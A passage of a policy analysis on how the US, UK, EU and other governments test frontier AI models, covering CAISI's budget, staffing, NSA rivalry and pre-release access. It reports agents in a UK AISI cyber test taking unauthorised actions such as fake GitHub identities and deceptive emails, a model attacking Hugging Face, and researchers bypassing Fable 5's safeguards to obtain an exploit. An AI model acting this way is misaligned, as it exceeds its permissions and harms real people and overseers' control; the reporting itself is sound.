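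For outside help there is the NIST AI Consortium. NIST invited organisations to join in a notice that the Federal Register (2023) carried on 2 November 2023, and membership eventually passed 280. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, products or models. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, called for new members and widened its purpose to include innovation and adoption. NIST described six task groups:

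- The first drafts standards for testing AI systems, which NIST then passes to private standards bodies to finish.
- Another builds a toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in ARIA, an existing NIST programme on that subject.
- A group on evaluation methods identifies gaps and open questions in the field.
- BENGAL, which works with the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models, with a view to using them in intelligence analysis.
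- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST restarted from the earlier consortium, shares ways of measuring those risks.

On its original project page, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But when the consortium reappeared under a new name, NIST had released no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

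At least one of the consortium's products is public. In January 2025 about 140 experts attended a consortium workshop on the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers and code interpreters. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, describes two ways to classify these tools. One sorts them by what they let a model do: perceive its surroundings, reason or act. The other sorts them by whether they can change things or only read them, and whether they work in a trusted environment. A tester could use the second to decide which agents to monitor most closely, since an agent that can both read the open internet and change files is easier to hijack and can do more damage. But the participants did not agree on a single scheme, and this is a modest result for such a large consortium.

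Activity has picked up since. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that work had slowed or stopped. In another group, Task Group 8, organisations that build and test highly capable agents now discuss how to monitor and contain them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The group's members commented on federal guidance that appeared in October.

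Outsiders may still find the consortium's work hard to follow, because the new membership agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph and requires them to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. According to the same paragraph, NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so the consortium can improve test methods but another body has to test the models.

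### The dispute over the security agencies

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, is the obvious alternative to CAISI for cyber testing. It has had an AI Security Center since 2023, and NSA (2025) describes the center as the focal point for securing AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Testing commercial models for the whole government is a much bigger job.

The argument over who should do that job began before the June order. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed national security officials, who argued that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce wanted to keep the work civilian. A third group,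 including the White House adviser David Sacks, worried that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever ran it.

CAISI lost influence quickly. It announced its three testing agreements on 5 May, and within days White House officials had the announcement removed from NIST's website while they finished the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Next Web reported that a draft of the order obtained by Axios would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave NIST only a consulting role. A week later it emerged that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues objected that the order had set up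 a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

Supporters of having security agencies do the testing argue mainly that those agencies hold relevant secrets. In cyber testing, these include what hostile states can already do and where the government's own networks are weak. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, though he wanted Commerce involved too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The test itself may also need to be kept secret. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect.

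The case for a civilian tester starts with developers taking part voluntarily. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating if testing became an intelligence function, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. Hickok adds that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Both predictions are plausible, but Commerce was also defending its own role, and there is little evidence yet either way. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers and said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he named no company that had handed over an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

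Openness also makes the results easier to correct. When a civilian centre publishes its method, outside researchers can find the mistakes. A developer whose model fails a classified benchmark may never learn why. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointing out that companies can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the "covered frontier model" label. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records.

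The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A separate directive in June required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA therefore has reasons to value the capability it is supposed to assess as a danger. It might still measure that capability accurately, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

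On balance, the evidence seems to support giving the NSA control of some tests for the sake of secrecy, but not moving the whole job there. CAISI's May agreements already allowed classified testing, and the NSA already belonged to TRAINS, so its experts could have worked under a civilian lead. That would have depended on the NSA's willingness to lend good people to another agency's programme. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, so an NSA-led process would leave biological and chemical risks to someone else. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and publish where possible. He called the NSA's cyber expertise "world-class" but argued that published findings help the whole research field (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

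The government has since moved some way towards it. On 16 October CAISI, CISA and the NSA's renamed Super Intelligence Security Center jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations. Later in October its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from their February 2025 agreement. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose the subject and the company did much of the building (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A centre with few staff can get more done this way, but it has to trust a firm that sells testing to both industry and government.

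### Who controls the centre?

In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

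Both could happen. The informality is more worrying, because if a finding disappears or is altered, Congress will struggle to establish who asked for the change. H.R. 9363 would openly give the director a place in White House policy-making, which offers the prominence without the hidden instructions. NIST's reputation for neutrality had not protected the centre from a White House that could remove its director and take down its web pages.

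Governments can also put some distance between testers and politicians by having an outside organisation run the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, where a university, company or non-profit does research for the government under a long-term contract. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. The Federation argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. The contractor's staff would not be civil servants, so a change of administration would affect them less directly, but Commerce would still hold the contract.

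### The British institute and the European regulator

The United Kingdom put its testing body, UK AISI, inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government formed in 2023, and it became an institute that November, at about the same time as CAISI. Like CAISI, it began without a statute or any power to demand models, and it has relied on agreements with developers. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and records wider partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

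The institute is a research organisation as much as a testing service. Its staff have studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models would sabotage safety research and how much AI raises workers' productivity. This breadth is useful when nobody knows which risk will matter next, and it probably helps attract researchers who want to publish. The institute has also published its own failures, disclosing in the third quarter of 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

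Britain has handled secret knowledge differently from the United States. UK AISI is a civilian institute that publishes cyber evaluations under its own name, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. But a ministry can easily redirect its own institute. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

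The European Union chose a regulator, the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024. The AI Act makes it responsible for supervising general-purpose models. It can require documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and demand access to the model through its interface or source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

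Only this design gives testers a way to deal with a developer that refuses to be tested. But developers have reason to tell a regulator no more than the law requires, whereas they may show a research partner a problem they don't yet understand. A regulator with legal power may also lack technical skill, which is presumably why the act allows outside experts. The act treats evaluation largely as a tool of enforcement, letting the AI Office test a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Enforcement has run for only four months, so there is little record to judge the design by. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has its own industrial policy, so it is no more independent of political leaders than CAISI or UK AISI.

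### Networks of existing institutes

Several governments have given the job of testing AI to an existing research body, or set up a small office to coordinate a group of them, rather than build a large new laboratory.

| Country | Launched | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | An institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which coordinates ministries and public research bodies |
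| Singapore | May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University took on the role |
| Canada | November 2024 | An office in the industry ministry, with research through the institute CIFAR and the National Research Council |
| South Korea | November 2024 | An institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| India | January 2025 | A hub that shares projects among universities and other research bodies |
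| China | February 2025 | The China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities, laboratories and state research institutes |

Using a network of existing institutions is quick and fairly cheap because they already have researchers and computers. It also suits work that a single central laboratory would do badly, such as testing models in India's many languages. Its weakness is that responsibility is divided among members with their own funders and priorities. A frontier model may arrive with only a few weeks for testing, so somebody has to put other work aside. A coordinating office without its own engineers can only ask members to do that.

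These bodies mostly do research and give advice, while other parts of government hold any powers over companies. They vary more in how secure their position is. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a legal basis, which CAISI still lacks. Joining the International Network lets a small institute share methods with larger ones. The network, whose members include Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, met in Seoul in July 2026.

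India and China are outside that network. China's association represents Chinese researchers in discussions abroad and is often treated as the counterpart of the Western institutes, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides which models reach the Chinese public. Since August 2023, it has required security assessments and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A foreign institute that agrees on a test method with the association would still have to persuade the regulator to use it.

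## Paying for the work and hiring the people

CAISI tests models from some of the world's richest companies on about $10 million a year. That is roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Such comparisons are rough because published figures mix money that governments have announced, legislatures have granted and agencies have spent.

### Requests, appropriations and spending

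The president requests a sum for an American agency, and Congress may pass a law authorising it, but the agency can spend only what Congress appropriates, usually for one fiscal year starting on 1 October. The agency then obligates the money, which means committing to pay for staff, contracts or grants.

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. The statement that accompanied the law, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so CAISI had no guaranteed minimum. CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

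CAISI's funding also includes a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to upgrade agencies' technology. Since May 2025, the fund has given priority to projects that agencies will repay in full, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay its loan in full, it can spend the money sooner but will have to repay it from later budgets.

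For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for an extra $16 million for CAISI on top of its base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million (NIST, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment of almost $1 million. No other NIST programme would get an increase, and the request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST's own laboratories, whose expertise CAISI draws on, would also lose money.

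Congress has not settled NIST's budget for fiscal 2027. The House committee's version would give NIST $1.3 billion. The Senate draft would give it $1.1 billion, and the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* has no separate figure for CAISI. A stopgap law holds spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is already preparing for another stopgap, which would run until 31 March. Stopgaps generally block new programmes and can lead agencies to slow their hiring, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding*. CAISI has therefore probably started fiscal 2027 on its old budget, and may stay on it for half the year.

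Even appropriated money can go unspent. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for all its AI work, including CAISI, but obligated only $38 million. It planned to catch up in 2026 by obligating $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. Vacancies would account for less than $3 million of the 2025 shortfall, since NIST had 81 AI posts, enough staff to fill 67 of them full-time, and salary and benefits of about $200,000 a post. Most of the delay must have been in contracts, grants and other purchases, so a bigger appropriation would not by itself have produced more testing that year.

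| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $10 million over two years | Loan to CAISI |
| $27 million | White House request for CAISI, fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million a year | Amount H.R. 9363 would authorise for CAISI; not law |
| $51 million | Appropriation for all NIST's AI work, fiscal 2025 |
| $38 million | Amount NIST obligated for that work, fiscal 2025 |
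| £66 million a year | UK AISI's budget |
| £240 million | UK AISI's allocation in the 2025 Spending Review |

### Comparing budgets across countries

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its funding is £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times. The two figures are consistent because Transformer counts the loan in CAISI's total.

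In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the British institute would get £240 million from the government's multi-year spending settlement. This is presumably the source of its £66 million annual budget, since it would cover about three and a half years at that rate. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions the two figures side by side, which could lead readers to add them together.

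Neither country's headline figure covers everything its testers can use. UK AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST and on staff from other agencies. If we count all of NIST's AI work, the American figure for 2026 rises to $56 million and the British advantage falls to about 1.6 times. That comparison understates the British advantage in testing, because much of NIST's AI money pays for standards and guidelines. For testing alone, the ratio is probably between 1.6 and eight, and closer to eight for frontier models.

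Other governments' figures are even harder to compare. The European Commission counted more than 125 staff in its AI Office in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy staff. The office outsources some of its technical work, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than CAISI gets.

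The US Energy Department's budget is a poor guide to what it spends on AI evaluation. Congress agreed to raise the budget of the department's Office of Science by about $160 million for fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. That office funds work ranging from particle physics to supercomputers, so only a budget line specifically for AI testing could be usefully compared with CAISI's funding.

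### What $10 million buys

NIST's request lists the 34 posts it would add to CAISI and the salary for each, which makes it possible to estimate what $10 million would buy. Twenty-nine of the posts are technical, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. The remaining five posts are for managers and administrators.

| Annual cost per technical employee | Amount | Basis |
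|---|---|---|
| Salary | $153,000 | Average for the 29 technical posts |
| Benefits | $56,000 | 37 per cent of salary, as in NIST's request |
| Share of managers and administrators | $25,000 | Five support posts for 29 technical ones |
| Office, laptop, travel, training and clearance | $66,000 | Assumption |
| Full cost | $300,000 | |

At $300,000 each, $10 million would pay for 33 technical employees but leave nothing for computing, outside experts or test data, which any real testing centre needs. The 34 new posts would cost $6.8 million in pay and benefits for a full year, and NIST plans to spend another $11 million alongside them on contracts, equipment, grants and other costs. If CAISI divided $10 million in the same proportions, it could afford about 16 technical employees.

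The request calls for CAISI to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse Chinese models and track the general state of AI. Sixteen people split across four subjects would form teams of about four, so one resignation would remove a quarter of a team. Higher pay would reduce the number of staff further. If CAISI had to double its full cost per person to $600,000 to compete with developers, $10 million would cover 16 people and no computing.

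UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff when it published its £66 million funding figure, which works out to at most £660,000 per technical employee. Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many total staff as CAISI. Because it has almost six times CAISI's funding, it has up to twice as much money per employee and can pay for more computing and outside research as well as more people.

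The White House request also sets targets for the extra money. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five by 2029. Published reports are a strange measure because officials told the centre in June to stop publishing. They also reflect its work poorly, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models that their developers had not released.

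### Hiring routes and their limits

The technical posts in NIST's request pay either $143,913 or $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", short periods of public service after which they would return to industry. A short term makes the lower pay easier to accept. But an evaluator who leaves after two years takes their knowledge of how earlier tests failed with them, and one who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to upset that company.

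President Biden tried to hire on a larger scale through an "AI talent surge" under Executive Order 14110. The White House said the surge had brought in more than 200 people by July 2024. They worked on AI across the whole government, so the total is a poor guide to how many could test a frontier model.

NIST has shrunk since then. The account that pays for its laboratories had 2,675 posts in fiscal 2025 but only enough staff to fill 2,218 of them full-time, and it has 2,450 posts for 2026. AI posts rose from 81 to 93 over the same period, so the administration protected AI while the other laboratories lost people. Congress tried to limit further losses. The 2026 spending package, as MeriTalk described it before passage, bars agencies from cutting more than 5 per cent of a programme's staff without congressional approval.

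The Trump administration's main new hiring route is the US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two-year terms. Order 14409 directed the personnel office to expand it for cybersecurity specialists. Some of those recruits could presumably build cyber tests, but the order has no similar provision for specialists in biology or in measuring AI. In Congress, S. 3952 includes a section on wider authority to hire critical technical experts and another on certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

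Even an effective hiring route takes time. NIST assumes that its 34 new posts would be vacant for an average of a quarter of their first year, giving it the equivalent of 25 full-time employees that year. Politics also narrows the pool of candidates. CAISI has recruited from developers before, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But after the White House removed Collin Burns as director within days, apparently over past work at Anthropic, other researchers from that company may doubt that they would keep a job there.

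Britain has gone further in recruiting from AI companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute can pay technical staff a large allowance on top of the civil service salary, and in 2025 it advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000 (about $193,000 at the same exchange rate). That is well above the top salary in NIST's request but far below what the leading developers can offer.

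Hiring from AI companies brings in people who know how frontier models are built and where to look for weaknesses. But these officials may be judging the work of former colleagues or their rivals. A testing body can reduce this conflict of interest by making staff sell their shares and keeping them off tests of a recent employer's models. In a team of 16, though, the excluded person may be the only one who knows how to do the test.

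### Borrowing staff from elsewhere

A government testing body that is short of evaluators can borrow them from other agencies, as CAISI does through the TRAINS Taskforce. If those agencies keep paying their staff, CAISI gets expertise without funding it from its own budget. But an agency can recall its staff when it is busy, and they bring its interests with them. The NSA, for example, helps measure AI models' hacking skills and also wants to use them.

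The Energy Department's national laboratories have large computers and weapons scientists who already hold security clearances. No testing centre could build that expertise on $10 million. Transformer notes that the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a laboratory may test the product of a firm that its parent department works with.

Governments can hire contractors faster than civil servants. NIST's request for CAISI includes about $3 million for research and development contracts and $2.1 million for other services from outside the government. But evaluation firms often want work from developers too. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit these firms' access and disregard their findings. A firm that hopes for repeat business therefore has reason to be lenient. A government can require contractors to disclose their other clients, but in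 a small market it may find few firms that have none.

Research agreements with companies cost the least. Developers have often given CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, access that the government could not buy with appropriated funds. Firms such as Scale AI have also assigned their own staff to work on CAISI's tests. In return, the company gains influence over what the government studies, and it can stop helping if it dislikes the results.

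Grants to universities keep testers more independent of the industry. UK AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK government, enough for at least 25 projects. But academics choose questions that interest them and need time to produce results, so grants are better suited to developing new methods than to testing a model due for release next month.

### How much money would be enough?

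Few people in Washington argue in public that CAISI has enough money. In April 2026 House members (2026) asked the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work fully. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The advocacy group ARI had earlier organised a letter calling for more NIST funding, and its signatories included AI companies. These companies have a motive to ask, since a well-funded voluntary tester might test models faster and make a licensing law seem less necessary, but that doesn't affect whether CAISI is short of staff.

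Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, told the July hearing that CAISI's work was urgent, citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He has suggested that the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, but the bill authorises only $20 million. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources pointed to House rules, which stop a committee from raising a bill's funding above the appropriators' ceiling, in this case $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the larger sum.

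The argument for a small team is that access and talent matter more than size. A few excellent evaluators with an unreleased model, weakened safeguards and borrowed weapons experts can learn more than a large staff using the public version. CAISI's record gives this some support. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. Dividing the centre's whole appropriation up to May 2026 by the 40 evaluations gives about $600,000 each, and the true cost is lower because the centre also did other work.

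CAISI's small size may limit what it finds. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's accounts of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, and three models are a small sample. Still, both institutes had access to leading models, and UK AISI, which has more staff and money, has more public findings.

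A sensible budget is probably well above $10 million, if only because computing and contracts take up so much of it. The $27 million requested would let CAISI build teams that could keep working after a member resigned. The case for $100 million depends on what Congress wants the centre to do. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that $20 million would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Even with UK AISI's budget, CAISI would have no power to make a developer or another agency act on its findings.

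## Getting access to models before release

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testing an unreleased closed model requires access from its developer. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force developers to give access, so both rely on agreements. The European Commission can legally demand access, but this power is most useful once a model is on the market.

### How a tester gets in

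The tester and the developer first sign an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding. In 2024 agreements with CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to their "major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The developer still largely sets the timetable, because nobody else knows when a model will be ready.

The developer then gives testers access to the model, most simply through an interface where they send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. This is enough for most tests of behaviour, but testers can't send classified questions, such as those about warheads, to a company's ordinary servers. According to NIST, CAISI's 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which solves this problem if the developer is willing to install the model there.

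Testers also need versions of the model with some or all of the safeguards removed, which developers frequently give CAISI. The public version of a model will usually refuse to write an attack on a bank's software, so testers who use only that version learn very little about whether the model could write one. A criminal who got round the safeguards, or a spy who stole the weights, would have the model's full ability. Testers therefore measure that ability on the version without safeguards, then try to break the safeguards on the version meant for the public.

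Documentation helps with the second job. UK AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it gave both bodies access at several stages of a model's development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that testers also received data from Anthropic's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Testers with only a few weeks need to be given this kind of information, which real attackers can spend months finding out for themselves.

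Models are riskier to test with their safeguards reduced. For a cyber test in July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. Any government that asks for a model with reduced safeguards needs those controls in place before it receives the model.

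Developers want to protect their weights and methods, and the government wants to protect its test questions and what it knows about foreign hackers. Order 14409 calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that the details had yet to be negotiated and advised developers to study them before taking part.

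In return, the developer has skilled testers attack its product before criminals do. OpenAI describes this work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and a summary by LLMBase reports that OpenAI fixed the problems CAISI found within one business day. The developer can also advertise the results. Quartz reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

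### American access up to May 2026

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of their own red-team tests for models above a computing threshold. It gave officials no right to test the models themselves, so the government could not check those results independently. The reporting rule lapsed in January 2025.

The 2024 agreements did not depend on the order's reporting rule, and they outlasted it. They covered only two companies and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

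CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said at the time that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This brought the number of developers with announced agreements to five, not including Meta.

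NIST gave no breakdown of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by then. The agreements cover tests both before and after release, so CAISI may have examined far fewer than 40 models before release. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, CAISI kept evaluating models internally after White House officials reportedly had the announcement taken down.

### The process in Order 14409

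CAISI's agreements cover whatever a company and the centre choose to test. The June order's separate process applies only to covered frontier models, which the NSA's director designates using the classified benchmark. The developer of such a model can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

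The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered a week of access would still comply. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days when the draft allowed 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch mistakes. The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The idea is sensible, but an extra assessor would need time, and the window for testing before release is already short.

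The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners either. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems and start building products before its competitors can. The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

### Two releases in June

The government intervened in two releases before it had finished designing the process. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

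A report by Amazon researchers triggered the controls. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed nothing unusual, because every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other testers could check the claim. If it is right, the controls responded to a weakness in a safeguard and prevented very little that an attacker couldn't already do.

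Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

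The government attached conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised the government early access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and significant computing power for the testers to use.

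Anthropic had let officials examine the models before launch, and the government still restricted them afterwards. A developer could reasonably conclude that taking part in tests offers little protection if someone finds a flaw later.

Two weeks after the controls began, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the public got it on 9 July.

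According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). When the wider release went ahead, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted".

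### What the August deadline produced

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework private.

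Officials went through the document the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies could not scan or photograph it, so even they have been working largely from memory.

The public details come from people briefed on those meetings, mostly as reported by Axios. The framework covers closed models that perform at the state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and have encouraged companies to submit versions close to launch.

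Under the leaked description, employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff, but the wording is vague and could refer to government employees. Restricting the developer's staff would be a significant step, because companies often use a model internally for months before they sell it, and most oversight proposals ignore that period.

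The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is odd because testing before release is worth more for open models, whose weights nobody can recall once downloaded, than for closed models, which a developer can withdraw or repair. The government presumably didn't want to burden American open-model developers with rules it couldn't apply to Chinese ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Some American open-model companies still dislike their exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

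Which companies joined is harder to establish. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both accounts could be true if companies accepted the terms without signing anything.

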